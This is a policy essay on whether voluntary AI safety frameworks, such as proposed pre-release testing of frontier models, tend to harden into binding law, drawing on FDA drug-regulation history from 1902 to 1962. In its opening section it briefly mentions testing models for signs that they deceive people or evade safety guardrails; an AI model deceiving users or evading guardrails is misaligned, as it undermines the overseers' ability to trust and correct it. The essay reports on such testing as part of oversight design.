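# Voluntary AI safety frameworks as a first step to binding regulation: the FDA and other historical precedents

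## What the argument claims

Voluntary AI safety frameworks are safety practices that AI developers adopt, on their own or by agreement with a government, without a legal duty to do so. Some company leaders, officials and policy analysts see them as a first step towards binding regulation. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (July 14, 2026), Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laboratories would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body had shown its assessment protocol to be "effective and robust", formalisation "could quickly follow", meaning a model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

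Industry would probably pay for most of this, under federal oversight, in an arrangement modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that polices US brokers. The tests would look for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or evades its safety guardrails. Models below the frontier would be exempt. The chief executives of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the plan within a day, and Elon Musk of xAI called it "certainly a good starting point for discussions", according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair; The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that he intends to spend more time on policy.

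Hassabis left open who would decide that the protocol had proved effective, and which law would then make it compulsory. The first question may be hard to settle. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published nine days later, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy warned that there is no settled science for assessing frontier AI. Models reach the top scores on benchmarks, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate loses its value when the system changes.

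Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, favours a federal agency modelled on the US aviation regulator, the FAA, that could block releases from its first day, while Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a US-led international forum. Amodei would therefore skip the voluntary stage on which Hassabis's plan depends. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested in the spring a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's review of drugs, and that the chief of staff publicly rebuked him for it.

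### Review, approval and hardening

Hassabis's plan begins with pre-market review and ends with approval regulation. In pre-market review, an outside body examines a product before it is sold. For AI models this is called pre-release review, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, does it when it tests unreleased models. A government can review products for years without any power to keep them off the market. Under approval regulation, a firm may not legally sell a product until a regulator approves it, and the regulator can refuse. The FDA regulates new drugs this way.

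The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 called for a voluntary review framework under which developers may give federal agencies access to their strongest models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. Such a framework is soft law, meaning rules or commitments that state expectations but that no court or agency can directly enforce. Another example is the accord on internal safety controls that six technology chiefs signed with Trump on September 29, 2026. It is 308 words long, uses "should" throughout, and attaches no consequences to a breach, according to AI Central's blog post *Incumbent Advantage*.

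Hardening means turning a voluntary practice into a legal duty. The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would harden the 30-day review. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release and generally carry out its recommendations before deployment, but they could go ahead if the government missed its own deadline.

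### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite the FDA, FINRA or aviation as precedents often treat three claims as one: law has sometimes followed voluntary schemes, the schemes helped cause the law, and the same will happen with AI.

The claim that law has followed voluntary schemes is the easiest of these to check. A handful of sound, dated case histories in which the law came to require an earlier voluntary practice is enough to show that this sometimes happens. Showing that it usually happens would also require counting the schemes that stayed voluntary or faded away. Advocates have little reason to collect those cases, so their lists of precedents probably make the shift to law look more common than it is.

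The order of events alone cannot show that a voluntary scheme helped cause a law. Firms often volunteer because they expect legislation if they do nothing, and the likelihood they assign to such a law is called the background threat. A scandal or a new danger can raise this threat, leading to a voluntary scheme within months and a statute a few years later, without the scheme contributing to the statute. Historians therefore have to ask what would have happened without the scheme. They can check whether laws came later, or not at all, in similar industries or countries that had no scheme, and whether lawmakers copied the scheme's text or relied on its results. Statistical studies can make similar comparisons across many cases, and survey experiments can test whether voluntary action reduces public support for a law. A scheme may also have a weaker influence, determining what a law contains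 without affecting whether or when it passes.

The claim about AI is a forecast, and past cases support it only to the extent that the conditions that mattered in them also hold for AI. These conditions plausibly include a test that measures the danger, an agency able to run it, a legislature willing to act, and enough time. The outlook for legislation after the November 2026 midterm elections was mixed. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring found support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier developers, but expected divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

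### How a voluntary scheme might lead to law

A voluntary scheme might lead to law by showing that a test works, by giving a government the skill and staff to run one, or by giving firms that comply a reason to want their rivals held to the same rules.

In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford called such commitments "a crucial stage in a well-established process". He argues mainly that if firms first try a practice voluntarily, lawmakers get evidence that it is workable and will not backfire. Harms are difficult to regulate in advance, he argues, and even a well-meant law can do damage. His example is the US National Environmental Policy Act, under which full reviews have sometimes taken more than four or five years and have stalled clean energy projects. He describes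 a progression from single company policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to joint commitments with governments, then to industry best practice and, where necessary, binding rules.

In Wildeford's account, governments codify a practice "where necessary", meaning when too few firms follow it or when it proves insufficient. Hassabis instead expects them to codify the test once it has been shown to work. A scheme could meet both conditions if the test were sound and some laboratories declined to take it. But if every laboratory joins and the scheme seems to work, Wildeford's reasoning gives a legislature little reason to step in.

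His main historical example is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through industry associations, and these later became the foundation of federal rules. He names no particular practice that became a particular rule, so the example supports only in general terms the claim that voluntary standards lead to binding ones. He also doubts that AI allows enough time for this process. Aviation had decades, while AI systems regularly go from random guessing to superhuman performance on a task in two or three years. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam at Austin collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, but lawmakers can't count on learning from an AI disaster in the same way, because a large enough one might leave nobody to legislate.

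Wildeford points out that courts can give a voluntary practice legal force without a new statute. In negligence cases, they often consider what similar companies do, so a precaution common in the industry can become part of the standard of reasonable care. This exposes a careless developer to liability after an accident, but it doesn't require anyone to pass a test before release.

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) is mainly concerned with government skill. The June 2026 order disclaims any mandatory licensing, but the essay finds "the scaffolding that a workable mandatory regime would need" in the same section of the order. The order has the NSA, working with other agencies, develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which a model qualifies for review. Cybersecurity suits this treatment because whether a model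 can exploit a real software vulnerability has a fairly objective answer. Whether a model could help someone build a bioweapon is much harder to test. Once a working benchmark exists, the essay argues, only a political choice separates voluntary from compulsory review. It favors compulsory review because a voluntary scheme cannot bind a laboratory that is reckless, one that a foreign adversary controls, or one that cooperates now and later changes its mind.

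The essay's claim that the order "quietly solves" the measurement problem went beyond the evidence, because the essay appeared within days of the order, when the agencies had only been told to build the benchmark. Trained testers and good benchmarks would help a later regulator, but they would be just as useful to a programme that stayed voluntary permanently.

Competition gives laboratories a reason to want rules that bind their rivals, because a laboratory that tests carefully spends time and money that a less careful one saves. Wildeford describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting although all would do better if all cooperated. He compares the remedy to labour law, which stops employers from undercutting one another on worker protection. Firms that already bear the cost of testing may therefore lobby for a law that imposes it on everyone.

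In a recent example, Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and submit to regular outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The policy framework behind the bill covers only companies that develop very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or budget more than $1 billion a year for AI research. The rules would therefore bind Anthropic's largest competitors but not small ones. The bill would also preempt some state rules on AI risk, meaning federal law would override them. A single national rulebook would be a gain in itself, so the draft does not show that the motive was to bind rivals.

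Critics describe the same behaviour as regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs. Axios notes that startups and open-source developers would find a certification process much harder to complete than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would. The September accord states that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". AI Central argues that if Congress did so, the signatories would have written the rules in advance and would already comply with them. These critics object to the kind of law that might result. If anything, their objection supports the prediction that voluntary commitments will harden into law, because powerful firms that stand to benefit from legislation have a reason to support it.

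In *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, Mingyan (Iris) Liu (2026) of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, compares two US schemes of the 2010s to find what turns a voluntary practice into a duty. One was the voluntary Cybersecurity Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2014. Two years later, the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganised the yearly security audits of federal agencies around the framework's five functions. In 2017, an executive order and a budget office memo gave agencies 90 days to report how they were implementing it, and an agency that did badly risked cuts to its technology budget. The framework then spread to the private sector through government contracts, and states such as Ohio and Utah gave firms with security programmes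 that met this standard a defence against data breach lawsuits.

Her other case is the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, which the Obama administration introduced in 2012 as a voluntary code, saying it wanted to put the code's principles into law. A 2015 draft bill would have let the Federal Trade Commission enforce them. Industry said the bill would slow innovation, consumer groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws, and no one in Congress sponsored it.

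Liu attributes the difference to the government's leverage. The executive branch controls its agencies' budgets and the terms of its contracts, but it had no such control over how private companies handled personal data, so it needed Congress. She concludes that the transition to hard law "doesn't happen naturally" and recommends using federal purchasing of AI to bring it about. Two cases cannot establish that this leverage was decisive. The cybersecurity case is fairly good evidence that voluntary guidance can supply the content of binding rules, since the 2017 order imposed the same framework that NIST had written as guidance. But it is a limited precedent for Hassabis's plan. The framework became binding for federal agencies and, through procurement rules, for their contractors, but Liu notes that it is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure in general. A rule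 that keeps untested models off the whole US market would reach far beyond government customers, and in that respect it resembles the privacy bill that failed.

### How a voluntary scheme might prevent law

Forestalling is the use of voluntary action to prevent or weaken a law that would otherwise have passed. *Kicking the Tires*, a May 2026 commentary from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, states this motive unusually openly. It proposes that laboratories voluntarily share with CAISI any models that have materially new capabilities. The benefits it lists include helping the laboratories avoid a popular backlash and "perhaps subvert more onerous, formal requirements".

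A voluntary scheme can forestall a law by reducing the pressure to pass one. When public alarm makes legislation likely, firms agree to tests, the alarm subsides, and legislators who would have had to act can point to the scheme instead. The features that might lead to a law can then work against it. Tests that perform well become evidence that a law is unnecessary. Government testers gain skill, but they depend on the laboratories' goodwill for access, which makes it awkward for them to press for a mandate. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that companies today grant this access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements. Firms that have settled into a mild scheme may also prefer it to a strict law, even one that would bind their rivals too.

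A firm can also drop a voluntary commitment once attention has moved on. Wildeford gives the example of Google, which promised in 2018, after employee protests, not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, and dropped the promise in 2025.

While a voluntary scheme is under way, it can be hard to tell whether it is hardening into binding law or forestalling it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies plan to create their own standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had first wanted federal oversight, as Stan (2026) observed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The new body could become the voluntary first stage of Hassabis's plan, or it could replace the federal regulator the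 plan was meant to produce. Whether the companies still lobby for a binding law after it opens will be a good indicator of which is happening. The result could also be mixed, with Congress passing a weaker law than it would have without the companies' scheme.

### An opponent who expects hardening

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March 2026, resisted even voluntary testing because of what it might lead to. In May the White House had a draft order ready that would let developers submit models up to 90 days before release. Sacks reportedly indicated at first that he would not oppose it. On the day of the planned signing he called Trump, as did Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta around the same time, and Trump postponed the order. Kahn, citing Politico, reports that Sacks feared the procedure would amount to a licensing regime and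 thought a future administration might easily make it mandatory. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last minute calls* relays a similar account from the Washington Post. *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) reports that the draft already contained a clause denying any authority for mandatory licensing, but that this did not reassure him.

Much of this rests on unnamed officials, and anyone campaigning against an order has a motive to present it as the start of something worse. Still, the objection shows that some people who oppose binding rules also believe that voluntary ones can harden into them. In Sacks's version, this hardening also requires less than in Hassabis's. A procedure already in place and a president who wanted to use it would be enough, even without proof that the tests work. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein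 (2026), who thought the order's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, conceded that a voluntary programme "can certainly become a template for a mandatory scheme". They doubted that this administration would make review mandatory, and described voluntary review as the furthest its policy would go, whereas supporters of mandatory review would have wanted it to be the minimum.

The order that Trump signed on June 2 set a 30-day window instead of a 90-day one. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites a single unnamed source who credits Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory. If the source is right, the expectation that the framework would become binding weakened it before it began. The clause against licensing gives opponents of binding rules only limited protection, because a later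 president can cancel an executive order and Congress can require what the order left voluntary, as Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would.

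## How the FDA gained its power over new drugs

Kevin Hassett suggested the system of drug approval as a model for AI. Congress built that system in stages, mostly between 1902 and 1962, and each stage was a binding law. For much of that period, the American Medical Association (AMA), the national association of US doctors, also ran a voluntary review of drugs alongside the statutes, but this review never became law.

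### Licences for vaccines, labels for drugs

The earliest of these laws, the Biologics Control Act of 1902, was strict but covered only vaccines, serums and antitoxins. *History of Federal Regulation*, an online chronology, lists it first among drug and device laws. Congress passed it the year after thirteen children in St. Louis died of tetanus from contaminated diphtheria antitoxin. The act barred companies from selling these products across state lines unless the federal government had licensed the plant that made them. Congress imposed this requirement without a voluntary stage first. Companies had to satisfy government inspectors to get a licence and to keep it.

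It treated ordinary medicines far more leniently. Many Americans treated themselves with "patent medicines", packaged remedies whose makers usually kept the ingredients secret. *The Formation and Early Work of the Drug Laboratory* (Swann, 2005) reports that some contained hidden opiates, cocaine or alcohol, and that their makers blackmailed newspapers into refusing critical articles. *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* (Javorsky) recounts how Harvey Wiley, chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, tested food preservatives such as formaldehyde on volunteers and took his findings to women's clubs and journalists. Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meatpacking industry, added to the alarm, and Congress passed the Pure Food and Drug Act in 1906.

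The act mainly required honest labels. A company did not have to test a medicine or show it to anyone before selling it. If the government objected, it had to prove in court that the product broke the law. Labels had to disclose certain dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, opium, cocaine and heroin. But officials could not stop the sale of even a lethal drug if it met its own standard of potency and carried a truthful label, as Cavers explains in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*. Cavers, a law professor, helped the Department of Agriculture draft the bill that eventually replaced the act, and he calls himself a biased judge of the result.

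Enforcement was weak too. In 1916 government chemists found that Clark Stanley's Snake Oil Liniment was mostly mineral oil, and Stanley paid a $20 fine. The Supreme Court had ruled that the ban on false labels did not cover claims about what a medicine could cure. Congress extended the ban to such claims in 1912, but only if they were "false and fraudulent", so prosecutors had to show that the seller meant to deceive. Under this rule, the maker of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics, won an acquittal even though diabetics who took it instead of insulin would die.

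### The doctors' own review

The AMA had set up its Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry in 1905, the year before the Pure Food and Drug Act. Companies were marketing many branded medicines to doctors, who had no good way of checking what was in them. *The American Medical Association's Work for Consumer Protection*, by Morris Fishbein, who edited the AMA's journal, describes how the council worked. The council advised the journal's editor on which medicines to advertise, to limit advertisements to products "of known composition and established merit". A laboratory checked whether a product contained what its maker claimed. Accepted products went into an annual book, *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, and their makers could advertise them in the AMA's publications. Companies paid no fee for the examination.

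The council's seal of acceptance was most valuable to companies that sold their drugs through doctors and did not advertise to the public, because it let them advertise in the AMA's journal and other reputable medical journals. Rejection could also bring bad publicity, because the AMA published the council's reports and the laboratory's findings and reprinted them in *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines*, which reached at least nine editions. In 1915, for example, the AMA's chemists found that Veracolate, a digestive remedy from Boston containing iron, quinine and strychnine, was "semisecret" in composition (Dushman, 2018, *Ads and Labels From Early 20th-Century Health Fraud Promotions*).

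Fishbein stressed that manufacturers paid nothing towards the examination of their products. But the AMA funded the work with money from its publications, which carried advertisements for accepted products. After 1924, drug advertising covered a growing share of the AMA's operating expenses, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*. The AMA therefore depended increasingly on income from the companies whose products it judged, though this does not show that the council lowered its standards.

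A product that the council rejected was still legal, and its maker could reach doctors by post or through travelling salesmen. Companies that sold patent medicines directly to the public had little use for the seal, and the council did not review their products. The AMA created a separate Bureau of Investigation for these medicines. The bureau could analyse a secret remedy and publish its ingredients, but could not take it off the shelves. Fishbein, writing while Congress was considering a new food and drug bill, thought that such a law might give consumers the protection they needed.

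### The bill of 1933

That bill began with Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture in Franklin Roosevelt's new administration. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration, which had taken over enforcement of the 1906 act, supplied most of the ideas. Senator Royal Copeland of New York, a doctor, introduced the bill on June 12, 1933. It would have let the FDA act against false advertising, required drug labels to list ingredients, and extended the law to cosmetics. It would also have banned any drug that was dangerous when taken as the label directed.

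The bill did not require companies to submit drugs for review before sale. The drafters' task was to strengthen a system in which the FDA looked for violations after they had occurred. Cavers thought a licensing system would have protected consumers much better, but he judged from the bill's later troubles that Congress would not have passed one. He also doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems of licensing drugs in general.

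Even this more modest bill took five years to pass. Hardly anyone defended the 1906 act, and many witnesses who attacked the new bill first conceded that the old law needed amending. Cavers writes that there was seldom reason to doubt some law would pass. In effect, the opponents hoped to forestall a strong law with one narrow enough to leave their business practices alone but respectable enough to convince the public that Congress had dealt with the problem.

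The bill's opponents had considerable influence because most members of Congress had affected companies in their districts. Newspapers and magazines, which earned money from drug advertisements, gave the bill little coverage. *The New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, because of a disturbance in the Senate galleries. The FDA could not legally spend public money to influence Congress, so it assembled an exhibition of harmful and fraudulent products that existing law gave it little or no power to act against. A columnist named the exhibition the "Chamber of Horrors".

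Some of the hardest fighting was over how the FDA could enforce the law. When the FDA thought a product dangerous or a gross fraud, it seized stocks in many places at once, and the maker then had to contest each seizure in a different court. The Proprietary Association, which represented patent medicine companies, wanted to end these multiple seizures. In 1935 the Senate voted 44 to 29 to allow only one seizure of a misbranded product at a time unless the product was imminently dangerous to health. A year later the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that would have let the FDA police advertising that affected health, and that vote ended the bill's chances in that Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which already regulated advertising, had lobbied hard to keep the job.

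As the Senate softened the advertising rules, more of the leading food and drug advertisers came to want stronger federal enforcement, concluding that only the FDA could control what Cavers calls the "black sheep" of their industries. This resembles the prediction that careful AI developers will want a law to bind careless ones. But Cavers also found that companies likely to gain from higher standards generally feared the added burdens more than they valued the advantage. The AMA gave the bill only lukewarm support and objected to the rule-making powers it gave the agriculture secretary.

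### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In 1937 sulfanilamide was a new and very effective drug against streptococcal infections, and patients had taken it safely as a tablet or powder. That June a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers wanted it as a liquid. The company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, a chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not toxicity. It then sent out 633 shipments, according to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), a history published in the FDA's magazine.

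Diethylene glycol is poisonous. A few animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have revealed this, but the law required neither. The product killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

The AMA was the first national body to respond. Doctors in Tulsa reported the deaths to it on October 11, and its laboratory identified the poison and warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA heard three days later and assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to trace the 240 gallons that Massengill had made. The agency and local officials recovered all but about six gallons. The FDA could seize the product only because its label was false. Pharmacists used the word "elixir" for solutions in alcohol, and this one contained none. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal power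 to recover it.

Cavers thought the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier bills, including the original 1933 bill. The FDA would have had a sounder basis for seizing the elixir, but only once it was on sale. Late in 1937 Copeland introduced a separate bill to fill this gap by requiring positive approval before sale. A company could not ship a drug that was not generally recognised as safe until the secretary of agriculture had found it "not unsafe for use". The Senate passed the bill without debate in May 1938.

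Congress eventually chose a different version, based on a House bill by Virgil Chapman of Kentucky. A company with a new drug had to file an application containing the drug's safety studies, ingredients, composition, manufacturing methods and proposed label, along with any samples the government asked for. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the secretary held a hearing and refused it. He could extend the period to 180 days if he needed more time.

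The secretary could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, without having to prove that it was dangerous. Missing evidence therefore counted against the company, whereas under the 1906 act the government had carried the whole burden of proof. But if the government missed its deadline, the company could sell the drug. Gottheimer and Lawler's AI bill contains a similar rule.

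Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on June 25, 1938. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (Wax, 1995) describes the law as shifting the FDA away from being a policing agency concerned mainly with confiscating drugs.

### How much the disaster explains

Ballentine says the deaths hastened a law that Congress had mostly finished debating. Cavers's more detailed account suggests the deaths did more to shape the law's contents. Congress would probably have passed some food and drug act anyway, but none of the earlier bills required new drugs to be reviewed before sale, and Cavers holds the disaster "directly responsible" for that requirement.

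Public alarm about the deaths from an untested drug produced a rule on testing drugs, but it did not get the FDA everything else it wanted. In March 1938, months after the disaster, Congress gave the FTC control of food and drug advertising. In June, apple growers who opposed limits on pesticide residues persuaded the House to make the secretary's regulations easier to challenge in court, though House and Senate negotiators then softened the provision.

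*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) uses the 1938 act to examine the "tragedy narrative" of regulation, in which a dramatic event exposes the dangers of an unregulated market, public opinion turns, and politicians respond with a law. This narrative competes with explanations based on regulatory capture. In a later interview on WNYC Studios' *The Life and Times of the FDA*, Daniel Carpenter said that the sulfanilamide deaths did the most to bring about pre-market approval. But he added that all sorts of crises happen, and that a law also requires an agency that the public, scientists and Congress trust reasonably well.

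Events before 1937 support the argument that a crisis is not enough. After the elixir deaths, FDA chief Walter Campbell reminded the public of dinitrophenol, a drug that had killed or blinded people for years, and of deaths from cinchophen, a painkiller that damaged the liver. Neither drug had led Congress to require safety tests. The elixir killed many people within weeks, and a single cheap test would have prevented the deaths, so the case for a law was unusually easy to explain.

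The government also helped shape what Congress learned from the disaster. In November 1937 the Senate asked the Department of Agriculture, the FDA's parent department, for a full account. The department presented the deaths as avoidable and called for a change in the law, and Congress redrafted the stalled bill based on its report, according to MDDUS's *Drugs that will take little lives*.

Carpenter's book *Reputation and Power* (2010) argues that the FDA's power came mainly from its reputation for protecting the public. According to *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review in Reason, the book documents how FDA officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence over the drug industry and the medical profession. A review in Jotwell says the agency gained its authority against opposition from the AMA and several powerful drug companies. *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and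 Technology, praises the historical research but finds the book less helpful on what motivates regulators. FDA officials had spent four years arguing for a stronger law when Elixir Sulfanilamide reached the market, so they had a case ready.

### Thalidomide and positive approval

The hardest test of the 1938 act came in 1960, when a US company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave to pregnant women for nausea. It had been on sale in Germany since 1957 and was available in dozens of countries. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who was in her first month as an FDA reviewer. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and knew of reports of nerve damage in long-term users. Each time the company resubmitted its application, she asked for more evidence, which restarted the 60-day review period. The company made dozens of visits to push for approval.

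Reports from Europe in 1961 linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. Javorsky puts the number of affected children at 10,000 or more. The safety application that Congress had required since the elixir deaths kept thalidomide off the US market, but only because a reviewer objected before each deadline. The drug still entered the country because the 1938 act let companies supply unapproved drugs to experts for experiments, and the applicant had sent it to many American doctors as a trial drug. President Kennedy asked women to check their medicine cabinets for it.

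As in 1937, a bill was already pending. Senator Estes Kefauver had held long hearings on drug prices, and his bill included a requirement that companies prove their drugs worked. After the thalidomide reports, Congress passed the Drug Amendments of 1962, also known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. A company now had to show through well-controlled studies that a drug was effective as well as safe, and it could not begin selling the drug until the FDA approved it, even if the FDA missed its deadline.

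The amendments also required companies to report adverse effects, meet manufacturing quality control standards and obtain informed consent from people in drug trials. They moved regulation of prescription drug advertising from the FTC to the FDA, reversing part of the FDA's defeat in 1938.

The Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths added a new idea to a bill that would probably have passed in some form, while thalidomide helped to pass ideas that were already in a bill. Thalidomide was a safety disaster, and existing US law had already given Kelsey the power to refuse the drug. The disaster did not show a need for proof of efficacy, a requirement that came from Kefauver's bill. Governments also responded to thalidomide differently. Britain, where the drug had been on sale, began with a voluntary review.

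Thalidomide also strengthened the FDA's reputation. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), Carpenter called Kelsey's refusal "the most vivid event" in building it. Congress extended pre-market approval to the riskiest medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, had injured many women. Until then, the FDA could generally act against a harmful device only once it was on sale.

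### A precedent for gradual regulation

The FDA's history shows that a country can adopt approval regulation gradually. The US took 56 years to get from the labelling rules of 1906 to the approval system of 1962. But the process started with a weak law, which differs from a voluntary framework even when both place few demands on companies. The 1906 act applied to every seller in interstate commerce, including those who would never have joined a voluntary scheme. It provided the government with inspectors and the power to seize goods, and officials learned from its failures in court what the law lacked. Cavers says the drafters of the 1933 bill took most of their proposals from the FDA and its experience of enforcing the old act.

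Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk, is one of the advocates who cite the FDA as a model for regulating AI. She describes the FDA's history as a series of laws prompted by scandals, and argues from it that voluntary commitments by AI companies cannot replace legal mandates. Her account does not mention the AMA's council. The history therefore supports her argument better than it supports Hassabis's plan, which depends on a voluntary stage.

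The council is the closest counterpart in this history to that stage. It had an independent laboratory and published standards, and companies had a commercial reason to take part. It operated for 33 years before Congress required any safety review of ordinary drugs, and Congress acted after an untested drug killed many people. The AMA ended the seal programme in 1955, seven years before the law required proof that a drug worked. There is little sign that the council delayed legislation either. The companies that fought the 1933 bill mostly argued for weaker legal rules, and did not cite the council as a reason to have none.

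A defender of voluntary frameworks could reply that the council and the FDA's informal practices supplied methods that the statutes later used. The 1938 application resembled the council's review. Under both, a company had to disclose what was in a drug and support its claims, and an outside body could check the composition. Many manufacturers had already dealt with the council, so the new requirements may have seemed more familiar to them.

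But the evidence for this link is mostly the resemblance. Cavers does not credit the council with any part of the 1938 act, and an AMA representative told the Senate in 1934 that the association had neither written nor driven the bill. However, Cavers advised the government only in 1933 and 1934, so he may not have known where the drafters of the new-drug section got their ideas. Fishbein offers evidence of indirect influence. He says much of the work of Consumers' Research, which tested products for the public, built on the AMA's. A co-founder of that group helped write *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, the 1933 bestseller that Cavers credits with making the defects of the old law widely known. Fishbein was hardly a neutral judge of the AMA's importance, but a voluntary review could plausibly have helped build support for a law in this way.

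The evidence that other private standards became law is firmer. Doctors and pharmacists had published the *United States Pharmacopeia*, a book of standards for the strength and purity of medicines, since 1820. The 1906 act made it and a similar book, the *National Formulary*, official standards for the drugs listed in them, and the 1938 act added their packaging requirements. But these books described how to make and identify known medicines. They did not involve reviewing new products before sale, and they did not cause Congress to act. The 1938 act also made a voluntary federal programme for certifying food colours compulsory, but that programme did not cover the safety of new drugs.

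The link between the FDA's informal practices and later law is clearer. Before 1938, the agency set limits for lead and arsenic on fruit by administrative order. These limits did not have the force of law, so officials who took a grower to court had to convince a jury that a tiny residue was dangerous. The 1938 act let the secretary set limits that courts would enforce. Reviewers of new drugs also began to consider whether a drug worked before the 1962 amendments required it, because a serious side effect may be acceptable in a treatment for a fatal disease but not in a headache pill.

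In both cases, the FDA used powers from an earlier law to work out a rule before Congress enacted it. The growers risked having their fruit seized, and after 1938 a drug company that ignored a reviewer's questions risked having its application refused, so neither case is an example of companies volunteering for a rule.

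## The FDA's voluntary programmes: which became law and which did not

The AMA's council was a private body, but the FDA and the Agriculture Department office it grew out of have also run voluntary programmes. Some became compulsory, while others have stayed voluntary for decades.

### The selection problem

People looking for precedents usually start with a current law and work back to a voluntary practice that came before it. This search finds only schemes that became law, so its examples can be accurate without showing how likely the next scheme is to become law. If 100 industries had adopted voluntary safety schemes, an essay with four examples would look much the same whether ten or 90 of the schemes had become law.

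Social scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable: choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain. It obscures why schemes become law as well as how often they do. If industry supported every scheme that became law, its support may look decisive, but industry may have supported just as many schemes that did not. Critics of voluntary frameworks make the same mistake when they list only the pledges that companies broke.

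A fairer method is to choose programmes by something other than their outcome, such as the agency that regulates the products. The five programmes compared here all cover products that the FDA regulates under successive versions of one statute, so differences between agencies or legal systems explain less of the variation. Some selection bias remains, because programmes that lasted or led to a law leave more records than those that officials quietly dropped. The five are therefore not a random sample even of the FDA's own programmes.

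### Food colours and cosmetics

At the start of the twentieth century, food makers used synthetic dyes made from coal tar, some of them toxic. The chemist Bernhard Hesse reviewed 80 dyes for the government, judged only 16 more or less harmless and recommended seven for general use in food, according to the Cereals & Grains Association. The Agriculture Department listed seven permitted colours in 1907. Manufacturers and users had asked for the regulations, according to the FDA's timeline. The department then set up a voluntary certification programme. To have a batch certified, a dye maker had to prove its identity and document its impurities. The department added ten more colours to the list over the next three decades.

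The 1938 act made certification compulsory and attached fees to it, according to FDA's *Color Additives History*. It also extended the requirement to drugs and to cosmetics other than hair dyes. Any product containing an uncertified coal-tar colour was now legally adulterated (Clark 1956, *Certification of Coal-Tar Colors*), so the government no longer had to show that a particular dye was harmful.

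This is the clearest case among the five of a voluntary programme becoming law, because Congress took a test the government already ran and required everyone to pass it. The programme probably did little to bring about the 1938 act, which came out of the long fight over the 1933 bill and the elixir deaths, but it supplied a ready-made rule for the act.

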